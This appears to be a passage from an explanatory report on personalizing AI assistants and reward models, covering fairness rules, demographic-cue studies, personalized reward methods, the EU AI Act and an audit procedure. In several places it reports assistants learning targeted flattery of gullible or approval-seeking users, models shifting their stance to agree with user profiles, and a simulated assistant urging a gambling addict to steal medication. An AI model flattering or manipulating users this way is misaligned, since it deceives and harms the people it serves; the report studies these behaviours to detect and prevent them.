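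No lower level can override a higher one, so a user may ask for a sarcastic assistant but not for one that helps build a bomb. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that setting the limits requires contestable value judgments. Their scheme also gives the most power to model providers, whose restrictions bind every application built on their models.

The limits mostly concern what a model says, so they can miss flattery, whose harm depends on who hears it. Praising a wrong answer is legal, and an approval-seeking student may sincerely prefer it. Flattery therefore passes all three levels unless the tutoring company adds its own rule, such as requiring the tutor to correct errors whatever the user prefers. The scheme allows for such a rule, but the company wouldn't learn from the scheme that it needs one.

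### Adapt only where every group gains

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a rule that a company can test. If a system uses a group trait, every group should do at least as well as it would under a version that ignores the trait. Every group should also do at least as well with its own version as it would with any other group's. In terms of each group's error rate R,

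R(own version) ≤ R(shared version)

R(own version) ≤ R(another group's version)

When both conditions hold, people who want accurate predictions have no reason to hide or misreport their group.

Suriyakumar and colleagues checked these conditions for clinical prediction models. With the usual set-up, a logistic regression with a separate term for each trait, four of six datasets had at least one group whose error rate was significantly higher than one of the conditions allows. On a sleep apnea dataset, adding age and sex cut the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4% but raised the error for women over 60 from 19.3% to 21.9%. The model had one adjustment for age and another for sex, so it couldn't represent a pattern specific to older women.

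The size of the problem is uncertain because each dataset had four to six groups and the tests used a 10% significance level. Some of the violations may be false alarms unless the tests were corrected for multiple comparisons. The simple remedy is to give the shared version to any group that does worse with personalization.

Adapting to students' true type satisfies both conditions. Compared with worked solutions for everyone, experts gain and novices lose nothing, and neither group would do better with the other's response. If the tutor adapts to wording instead, the result depends on how the company groups students. Students who write technically gain 4.5 points on average and those who write plainly lose nothing, so the company finds no problem if it groups students by wording. If it groups them by true type, it finds that novices lose 4 points. The company therefore needs to record the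 true type of at least some students, even if the tutor never uses it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that their conditions offer no guarantee to individuals and assume that the measured performance is what people want. In the flattering tutor example, praising only approval-seeking students therefore satisfies both conditions if the company measures thumbs-up, but violates the rule if it measures quiz results.

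### Traits that matter and traits that stand in for something else

A trait can predict how well a response works without being the reason. The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and James Robins (2007), in *Four Types of Effect Modification*, classified the ways in which this can happen. In the tutoring example, suppose that prior knowledge is what determines whether a hint works:

| Type | How the trait relates to the effect | Example |
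|---|---|---|
| Direct | The trait itself changes the effect | Prior knowledge |
| Indirect | The trait influences what changes the effect | Having taken an earlier course |
| By proxy | The trait results from what changes the effect | Technical wording |
| By common cause | The trait and what changes the effect have the same cause | Subscribing to a maths magazine, because interest leads to both |

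All four traits would show a real interaction in a randomized experiment, and a reward model could use any of them to predict who benefits from hints. But changing a trait doesn't always change the benefit. Taking a course should make hints work better for a student, while picking up technical phrases or a magazine subscription would not. If a school gave every pupil the magazine, a reward model that relied on subscriptions would start favoring hints for novices.

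The distinction is especially important for race. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that race in a clinical model may stand in for social conditions that affect health. A model that uses race can then make health differences between groups look fixed and distract from their causes. They recommend including race only when there is evidence that doing so helps.

Models may also respond to a cue without drawing any conclusion about the group behind it. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three language models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race or gender through names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit statements, and measured how each cue changed the answers. The right answers didn't depend on either trait.

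When cues were of the same kind, such as names, those for Black and White users changed the answers in nearly the same way, with an average correlation of 0.98. Different kinds of cue for the same race had a correlation of only 0.66. So how the answers changed depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it indicated. One model, OLMo-2, never guessed from African American dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers.

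This makes single-cue audits unreliable. A single cue pointed to a different direction of bias than most cues did in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, and some of these differences were tiny. But in eight of nine model-task combinations, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results.

OpenAI's study of fairness towards users, described earlier, varied only the users' names. In the tests by Tonneau and colleagues, names produced almost no difference between groups. The low rates of harmful stereotypes that OpenAI found are therefore evidence about the effect of names, but much weaker evidence about the effect of dialect or a stated identity.

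### Five questions, applied to three cases

Each rule captures something that the others miss, and together they suggest five questions:

- Does the outcome track the user's interests?
- Does the trait itself matter, or does it stand in for something else?
- Does the adaptation change how the assistant presents the facts, or which facts it gives?
- Is any group worse off than it would be under one shared response?
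- Can the user see and correct what the system has inferred?

| | Hints for experts | Flattery for gullible users | Sex-specific medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's interests | Yes, if the outcome is a quiz | No, if the outcome is a rating | Yes, if the outcome is health |
| The trait itself | Knowledge matters, and wording stands in for it | Gullibility matters | Sometimes |
| Presentation or facts | Presentation | Facts, because the user doesn't learn of the error | Facts, because the correct ones differ |
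| Any group worse off | No if the tutor knows the type, but novices are if it relies on wording | Yes, the gullible users | Mainly people whose sex the model gets wrong |
| See and correct | Easy to offer | Would defeat the purpose | Easy if the model asks |

Flattery shows why the answers to these questions can't simply be added up. Gullibility directly changes how a user responds to praise, so flattery does more clearly well on the question about the trait than hints based on wording do. But this doesn't justify flattery, because the trait matters only in making the user easier to exploit. The question about interests has to come first, because without a good answer to it, a company can't tell whether a group is worse off.

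Adapting to gullibility can be legitimate, however. An assistant could respond to signs of it by giving clearer warnings about scams, which would serve the interests of the same users that the assistants in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to target. Some users would find the warnings patronizing, and few would like to hear that an assistant considers them gullible, so letting users see the inference can conflict with treating them kindly.

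Telling users why a response was adapted to them helps separate legitimate personalization from bias. A warning still works if the user knows it was added because the offer resembles a common scam, but praise for a wrong answer stops working once the user knows it was given because they seem to want approval.

Equal treatment conflicts with accuracy in medical advice, so a chatbot should give different users different facts. Even then, sex may only stand in for the trait that matters. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women, because women on average clear it from the body more slowly. Clearance speed also varies among women, and a doctor who could measure it wouldn't need to know the patient's sex to choose the dose. Since a chatbot can't measure it, sex is a reasonable substitute if the chatbot has the user's sex right.

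Guessing a user's sex from their voice is risky. Ambilduke and colleagues gave speech models health questions whose answers depend on biological sex and told them to personalize the answer to the speaker's voice, which was synthetic. The models chose the right answer for 83% of female voices but only 32% of male ones, although most of them could classify speakers by gender accurately. Without any voice or gender label, they already preferred the answer for women 78% of the time. When the text stated the user's gender, accuracy was close to perfect. A voice also doesn't prove the speaker's sex, which is another reason to ask the user.

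With hints, relying on wording raises the overall pass rate but lowers it for novices. A company that wants the most passes would accept this, but Suriyakumar and colleagues' rule would let the novices veto it. The veto seems right here because the company could avoid the loss by finding out what its students know. It would be harder to defend if the loss were tiny, the gain to others large, and no better information available.

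User control can also conflict with the user's interests. If students can correct the tutor's guess, some expert students will claim to be novices because a worked solution gets the homework done faster. Suriyakumar and colleagues' conditions ensure that honest students do best on the quiz, but students may not care about the quiz. The company then has to choose between what a student wants today and the result it measures next week. For adults, there is a strong case for letting the student decide, as long as the tutor explains the likely downside.

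### Judging a person by the group's average

When a student's record is short, shrinkage makes the tutor rely mainly on the average for students of that type. This is statistically sound, but it is also what people usually mean by stereotyping. Kirk and colleagues warn that a model with little data on a user may use data from similar users, which places people in categories they never agreed to.

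A tutor that ignores the group and gives everyone worked solutions still relies on an average, that of all students, which is a worse guide to experts than their own group's average. The alternative is to learn more about the person. If the tutor asked students whether they had studied the subject before, and their answers revealed their type, more of them would pass than if it guessed from their wording, and novices would no longer lose out. The case for guessing is weak when one question can achieve this.

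Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, studied how language models use group information. They had seven models predict how 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, answered 55 questions. The models received either no information about the person, a demographic profile, or a conversation that a simulated user had written from the profile. Zhong and colleagues counted how often a model's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. Answers from other people in the same group were closer about 50% of the time.

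With profiles, predictions improved for five of the seven models. For 55% to 83% of people, the answers those five models predicted were closer to the group's answers than the person's own answers were. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models improve by replacing individuals with stereotypes.

That measure doesn't distinguish stereotypes from sensible guesses. A model given only someone's profile can hardly do better than predict the group's typical answers, and if it did so perfectly, nearly everyone would count as pulled towards their group. Better evidence of stereotyping is that five models exaggerated the differences between groups, which accurate group averages would not do. One of the smaller models also pulled 69% of people towards their groups even though the profiles made its predictions worse.

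Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered the average pull from 66% to 44%. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that conversation preserves individuality. But the five models that had improved with profiles became less accurate, and the simulated users were given little information beyond the profiles, so the group may just have been harder to identify from a conversation. A test with 80 real conversations is more encouraging because it also found less pull in three of four models, but it doesn't establish that the models understood those users better.

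### Profiles that narrow the answer

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a model has unnecessary information about the user. They gave 13 models the same questions with no user information, with a profile, with memories of earlier conversations, and with both. The profiles covered ten traits, including age, health and preferences. The memories were related to the question but didn't help answer it.

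For questions seeking advice, one study collected the suggestions that a model made to 50 profiles and identified which would be useful to each person. On average, models gave 81% of the suggestions useful to a person when they had no information about that person, 55% when they had memories, and 43% when they had a profile. The useful suggestions they left out varied with the user's gender, age and physical health.

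A shorter list isn't always worse, because a model may cover fewer options in more depth. A language model also judged which suggestions were useful, though human checkers agreed with it about 84% of the time. But if the model omits an option because of a user's sex or health, that user will probably never find out, so disclosure matters even when every suggestion in the answer is good.

Profiles also made the models side with users more. On a scale where 100 means no drift towards the user's preferences, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 55 to 1 when it received a profile. Reversing the stated preference reversed the stance of 95% of responses. The scale counts any movement towards the user, so some of the drift may be appropriate. Human raters' views of the responses' usefulness didn't change in proportion.

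Wang, Wu and colleagues also took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tested each with 20 user profiles. Answers to 5.5% of the questions showed a bias specific to one profile, while 57.8% showed a general tendency to agree. The flattery in these tests was therefore mostly indiscriminate, unlike the targeted flattery in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

### Company rules and the law

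Companies have written some of these principles into their rules for models. Kirk and colleagues cite an early example, DeepMind's rule that its Sparrow chatbot should not make assumptions about the user. Read literally, the rule would prohibit adapting to anything the user hadn't stated.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec come closer to letting only the presentation of an answer vary. For objective questions, the factual content should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The assistant may acknowledge why someone holds a view, but it should not change its own position merely to agree. Under this rule, a tutor could give experts hints but could not tell approval-seeking students that a wrong answer is right.

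Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on the user's interests. It accepts a person's reliance on the model if they would endorse it on reflection, and rejects flattery or engagement that doesn't serve them. This addresses the problem of an outcome that rewards exploitation, but click logs don't show whether a person would, on reflection, endorse relying on the model. Both documents describe how a model should behave, but they don't guarantee that a reward model trained on user outcomes will reward that behaviour.

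The law is narrower. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect, so a company couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody intended the model to learn this.

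The list of vulnerabilities does not include gullibility or a need for approval. The same article separately prohibits using purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques against anyone, but that prohibition also requires significant harm. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, an assistant encouraged a person with a gambling addiction to steal medication, which could plausibly meet that standard. A tutor that praised approval-seeking adults until more of them failed a quiz probably would not.

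## How can developers keep the warranted differences and remove the rest?

Whichever rule a company adopts, it must first find out which differences between its users are real. This is harder when the assistant already adapts to its users, because each type of user no longer sees the alternative responses.

### Randomizing within each type

Developers can choose some of the responses at random. The tutoring company would sort students into novices and experts and, within each type, randomly assign hints and worked solutions with known odds, so that both types get both responses. Novices who got hints would then differ from novices who got worked solutions only by luck, so comparing their pass rates would estimate the effect of giving novices a hint instead of a worked solution.

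The odds don't have to be even. Suppose the company is already fairly confident about who needs what, and gives only 10% of each type the less suitable response. That lowers novices' pass rate by 2 points and experts' by 1, whereas an even split would lower them by 10 and 5. The price is a larger experiment. With one quiz per student, an 80% chance of detecting each effect requires roughly this many students:

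| | Even split | 10% get the less suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (20-point effect) | 190 | 520 |
| Experts (10-point effect) | 390 | 1,330 |

The cautious version needs about three times as many students, yet it causes fewer extra failures in total, about 24 compared with 39.

If the randomization odds differ between types, the company has to estimate the effects separately for each type, or the pooled estimate will weight the types unequally. It doesn't need to know everyone's type in advance, because it can randomize all students at the same odds and give a sample of them a placement test at sign-up. It should also vary features such as hint length independently of type, so that it doesn't mistake their effects for effects of type.

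Nobody can randomize a user's type. If experts mostly ask about geometry, the effect of hints on them may still be due to the subject rather than their expertise, and the company would have to compare the two types within each subject to find out. Randomization also can't fix a bad outcome measure, as in the flattery example.

### Giving each user a departure from a shared reward

User types are often unknown or too coarse. In that case, a developer can fit a reward model in which users share most parameters and each user has a few of their own.

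The simplest version comes from Google DeepMind. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, score response r to prompt x for user u as a weighted sum:

s(u, x, r) = w₁(u) φ₁(x, r) + w₂(u) φ₂(x, r) + …

All users share the features φ, but each user has their own weights w. In an AI tutor, one feature might measure how much of the solution a response reveals, with a positive weight for novices and a negative one for experts. The developer trains the features and weights together on comparisons labeled with anonymous user IDs. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only that user's weights by ordinary logistic regression.

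To test this, Barreto and colleagues defined 8,192 possible synthetic users, each of whom liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. When they instead learned the features from pooled data without user IDs and fitted personal weights afterwards, the model did no better than one with no personal weights. A reward model trained on anonymous data may therefore already have lost the information needed for personalization. However, the test favours the method because the synthetic users' tastes were weighted sums of a few features, as the method assumes.

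Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's error in training can differ from its error on users in general. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never reaches zero, however many labels each rater gives. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is tightest with one label each from as many raters as possible. This approach works well for learning about a population, but learning what one person needs takes repeated comparisons from that person, so a company with a limited budget has to decide which it wants more.

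Personal weights from a few comparisons are unreliable. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, therefore represent each user as a probability distribution instead of a point:

1. A network turns each of the user's past comparisons into a bell curve over a space of possible preferences.
2. Multiplying the curves gives one curve for the user, in which the more precise comparisons count for more.
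3. The method measures how close that curve is to each of several shared preference profiles. Each profile has its own reward function, and closer profiles get more weight.
4. If the weighted profiles disagree about two responses, the predicted preference moves towards 50%.

The last step uses the formula

P(r beats r′) = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where m is the weighted average lead of r over r′ and v is the variance of that lead across profiles. Suppose a student falls halfway between two profiles, one favouring a hint by 3 and the other favouring a worked solution by 1. Then m is 1 and v is 4, and the predicted chance that the hint wins is 65% instead of 73%. The adjustment never changes which response scores higher for given weights. Its main role is in training, where it weakens the influence of ambiguous users.

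On simulated users from the PersonalLLM dataset, this method predicted 95.3% of choices, compared with 90.4% for one shared reward model. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences, the gain was smaller, from 60.1% to 61.8%.

### Isolating what the user terms contribute

A personalized model can beat a shared one for reasons unrelated to personalization, such as better training. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, offer a way to check. They write the reward as

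s(u, x, r) = e(x, r)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ(u))

Here e(x, r) is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the prompt and response. V contains a few directions in that space, such as "reveals more of the solution". The weights w̄ are the same for everyone, and δ(u) is user u's departure from them. Weights can be negative, so the model can represent two users who want opposite things. After fitting the model, the developer sets every δ(u) to zero and measures accuracy again. The drop in accuracy is the amount the user terms contributed.

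In the tutoring example, suppose equal numbers of novices and experts take two quizzes, and such a model predicts which response won for the students who passed exactly one. If the shared term favours worked solutions, the model would be right 56% of the time using that term alone, and 69% of the time with user terms that captured each student's type. Setting the user terms to zero would therefore lower its accuracy by 13 percentage points.

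Eldagla and colleagues used real data from 200 people in Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. Setting the user terms to zero changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise. The result was similar without the penalty that keeps those terms small, and when the test included only people with at least 200 comparisons. The user terms had no reliable benefit on PRISM either. The shared term, however, predicted choices on Community Alignment about 3 points better than the original reward model, including the choices of people not in its training data.

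A result like this could mean that users hardly differ or that the method can't detect their differences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on differences they had planted. With 60 synthetic users who often wanted opposite things, a user's own direction predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared direction predicted 52%. When they added artificial preferences to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have found strong differences of this kind, but they acknowledge that it could have missed weaker ones or ones that the language model represents differently.

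Lee and colleagues' gain on PRISM doesn't necessarily contradict this, because they compared two separately trained models, not one model with and without its user terms. When they removed the adjustment for uncertainty from training, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the shared model's 60.1%. So at least some of the gain may come from handling noisy labels better rather than from using information about the user.

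Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the released code for LoRe, an earlier method with a similar structure. The code formatted preferred responses as plain text but rejected ones as programming lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation. After they fixed the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

### Two labels from the same person

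When a company has to give everyone the same response, it needs to know which one is best on average. Anonymous preference labels can lead it to choose the wrong one. In the earlier example, 60% of users prefer response A by 2 log-odds and 40% prefer B by 4, so A wins 53.6% of comparisons although B has the higher mean reward.

Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from the same person allow a partial correction. If everyone were alike, a person who made the comparison twice would choose A both times 0.536², or 29%, of the time. With these two groups, the figure is 47%, because the same people keep choosing A. The difference is the variance of users' chances of choosing A:

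0.466 − 0.536² = 0.179

Dividing this by the squared slope of the logistic function at the mean reward difference, m, gives an estimate of V, the variance of the reward difference across users. Training then fits

P(A beats B) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V

where σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function. Ordinary training leaves out the second term, which amounts to assuming that everyone agrees.

The developer trains a model on different comparisons by the same person to predict how often a person makes both of two particular choices, then applies it to one comparison paired with itself, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. The developer needs only a record of which labels came from the same user, not who the user was.

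The correction is rough when groups disagree strongly. In this example, even with the correct value of m, it would estimate V at 3.1 when the true value is 8.6. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only in a small simulation with 40 prompts and 40 possible responses. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest mean reward. Strengthening the correction beyond its theoretical value worked better still.

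The correction improves the one response everyone gets, but it doesn't identify the users who need a different one. A company with quiz scores from randomized responses can average those scores instead.

### How personalized reward models do in tests

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets:

| Dataset | Users | Comparisons with any disagreement | Result |
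|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 5 people judging summaries of Reddit posts | 49% | Nearly all methods did about equally well |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models standing in for users | 87% | The best personalized methods were clearly ahead |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users with opposing tastes | 100% | Personalization helped most |

When users disagreed strongly, the performance gap between methods reached 36%. The best method, which learns a short vector for each user alongside a shared model, did up to 6% better than training a separate reward model for each user. But personalization helped least on the only dataset with labels from real people.

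One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. For this user, the shared reward model failed, a separate model worked well, and the method that performed best overall was only partly successful. An average over users would hide these differences.

Personalizing a reward model can lower its scores on safety and reasoning tests. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model already trained for both abilities and fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences. Its scores on standard tests fell by up to 20% with the two simulated datasets but hardly changed with TL;DR. The earlier training may have faded only because the new data didn't reinforce it, but developers would have the same problem either way. They should repeat their safety tests after personalizing a reward model, and they could keep a separate safety reward that no user's preferences can alter.

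*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer reward models on 2,830 questions from people with known criteria for a good answer. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that met the person's criteria and one that avoided them. No reward model picked the right response more than 75.9% of the time in any subject area, and models fine-tuned for personalization did no better than ordinary ones.

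This is weaker evidence about personalization than it seems. In the main test, the reward models did not see the user's profile, so they could do better than chance only where personal criteria overlapped with general quality. Human raters also found the rejected responses slightly less helpful. Gemini-3-Flash, which had written the responses, scored highest.

Even an accurate reward model may not produce better responses. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, used reward models to steer a language model word by word as it wrote, which takes fewer resources than training a separate assistant for each user. They checked whether the steered model would rank people's preferred responses above the rejected ones. On TL;DR, the reward model's accuracy only weakly predicted how well the steered model did this, with rank correlations between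 0.08 and 0.31. On PRISM, one shared reward model was more accurate (64.5%) than any of the seven personalized ones (at most 62.7%).

They then had the model write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the titles that the researchers had chosen. With their largest language model, the results included:

| Method | Reward model's accuracy | Word overlap with the real title (0–100) |
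|---|---|---|
| No steering | None used | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Similar examples of the user's preferences in the prompt | None used | 48.9 |

A 20-point gap in accuracy made no difference to the titles, and showing the model examples of what the user liked worked best. Letting a reward model judge its own results was badly misleading. In 99.8% of cases, one shared reward model preferred the titles it had steered, although their overlap with the real titles had fallen slightly.

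Steering word by word requires the reward model to score unfinished text, so training an assistant with reinforcement learning might work better. Whether examples in the prompt work may also depend on the task. In Barreto and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given ten of a synthetic user's choices and predicted the user's other choices no better than chance. A researcher's past titles show a style directly, but a model has to infer a liking for adverbs from ten choices.

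### PAFO and minority users

Training on pooled comparisons favours common preferences even when the model has a separate term for each user. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, try to help users with rare preferences without harming the rest. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a personalized reward model on everyone.
2. Make a copy for each minority group and continue training it on that group's comparisons alone.
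3. Train one final model to match, for each comparison, the score difference given by the model for that user's group, while still learning from the original labels.

The tests used two datasets adapted to contain minorities. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15% of simulated users whose preferences had the least support among the other users. In DSP, each user was assigned one of five preference types, three of which had 5% of users each.

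| Accuracy, minority / majority | Personal-LLM | DSP |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 56.7% / 87.9% | 31.5% / 78.8% |
| Personalized model that PAFO starts from | 70.3% / 89.3% | 69.7% / 78.4% |
| Giving minority examples more weight | 73.3% / 90.1% | 72.7% / 76.4% |
| Minority model alone | 86.7% / 74.5% | 82.7% / 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% / 91.1% | 74.5% / 78.7% |

On DSP, the shared model did much worse than chance for minority users, so it usually ranked responses in the opposite order from theirs. PAFO raised minority accuracy by almost 5 points over the personalized model it starts from, without lowering majority accuracy, but it recovered only part of what the minority models had learned. On Personal-LLM, giving minority examples more weight also helped both groups, so a company could reasonably try that first.

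PAFO needs group labels only during training, but the final model still takes a user ID and examples of the user's past choices. It also treats every rare preference as worth predicting. If the company used thumbs-up as its label, the approval-seeking students would be a minority that a shared model predicts badly, and PAFO would help the reward model learn that they like praise for wrong answers.

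### An audit that a team could run

Higher accuracy doesn't show whether a difference is warranted, and none of these tests used delayed outcomes from real users. A company therefore has to check its own system, and four checks would cover most of what can go wrong.

Developers can first estimate the effects by type on randomized data not used to train the reward model, then compare each type's measured effect of a hint with the gap between the reward model's scores for a hint and a worked solution. If they test 20 types that don't differ, they should expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% level, so they should confirm any surprising effect on new data.

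Next, the team should run the prompt swap test with at least two fixed responses, so it can see whether their ranking changes. It should vary the stated type, the wording and the earlier conversation separately, because Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues can give opposite results. If the reward model has user terms, the team should also score one user's prompts with another user's terms.

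For the third check, developers can randomly assign users to the personalized assistant or to one trained on a shared reward, then compare the two assistants' outcomes within each type of student. They should group students by their true types, not the types that the tutor guessed. Detecting small harms requires large experiments. For example, reliably detecting the 4-point loss that novices suffered when the tutor relied on wording would take about 2,400 novices in each arm.

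Finally, the team should repeat the comparisons with a second outcome measured later, such as an end-of-term exam. It should choose this outcome before seeing any results.

| Check | Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Effects by type | Opposite signs, both clearly different from zero | Adapting the response to the type, if the later outcome agrees |
| Effects by type | Same sign, different sizes | One response for everyone |
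| Effects by type | Too uncertain to tell | The shared response for now, and more randomized data |
| Prompt swap | Rankings change in line with the measured effects | Keeping the dependence |
| Prompt swap | Rankings change with a trait that has no measured effect | Training the dependence out |
| Prompt swap | Only the overall level of the scores changes | No change, if training compares responses to the same prompt |
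| Prompt swap | Rankings stay the same although the effects cross | Giving the model better information about the user |
| Comparison with the shared model | No group does worse | Releasing the personalized version, if the later outcome agrees |
| Comparison with the shared model | One group does worse | Giving that group the shared version |
| Later outcome | Agrees with the first | Adapting with more confidence |
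| Later outcome | Reverses for some type | Ending the adaptation for that type and changing the reward |
| Later outcome | Too uncertain to tell | A small trial at most, while measurement continues |

The result on the later outcome can override all the other checks. If the company measured only thumbs-up, praising approval-seeking students would pass the first three checks. If about 70% of these students normally pass the quiz, detecting the 15-point drop in their pass rate would take about 160 approval-seeking students in each arm, which would require about 3,200 students overall.

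A reward model that relies on technical wording could pass the prompt swap test and still harm some novices. Developers would catch this by comparing its results for each true user type with those of the shared model.

### Privacy, new users and lost adaptation

Every method that learns about individuals needs records linking several responses to one person. Those records can identify people by meaningless numbers. Barreto and colleagues note that a user's weights could be learned locally while the shared features come from a central system. Keeping the weights on the user's device would make them less exposed. But weights that predict what someone will like could also reveal that the person is easy to flatter, so a company should protect them as sensitive data.

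The audit creates its own privacy problem because it requires knowing some users' true types. A sample of volunteers is usually enough, but volunteers may differ from other users, and a small group may include too few volunteers.

New users have no record to learn from. In Dong and colleagues' tests on simulated users, the most adaptable method needed 30 to 300 comparisons to come close to a model trained on a user's full data. Lee and colleagues report gains on PRISM with one to nine comparisons, and their largest lead over the next-best method, 1.9%, came after one. Eldagla and colleagues found that fitting a user term to five comparisons lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.4%, and that a term fitted to fifty still didn't beat the shared term. All of these comparisons are quick preference labels, whereas thirty comparisons of quiz results would take most students longer than the course.

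More data may not be enough if it contains only choices. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study a reward model that reads a new user's past choices from its prompt. They prove that a simplified, single-layer version can stay wrong about some users however many choices it is given. Adding the time each choice took solves the problem in their theory, because quick choices suggest strong preferences. The proof doesn't cover the much larger networks that companies use.

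For most new users, it is sensible to start with the shared response and a direct question about their background. As a user's record grows, shrinkage can gradually give that record more weight.

Removing dependence on user type also makes outcomes worse for some users. Suppose the tutoring company used invariance training to make its tutor ignore every sign of expertise, and the tutor then gave everyone worked solutions. Novices' pass rate would be 4 points higher than with a tutor that relies on wording, but experts' would be 9 points lower.

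So the company should impose invariance only to specific traits, and only for requests where the first check found that the trait doesn't matter. It should also check how precise that finding is. If the interval for the difference in effects runs from −8 to +8 points, the data can't rule out that ignoring the trait would give some students a response that lowers their pass rate by several points.
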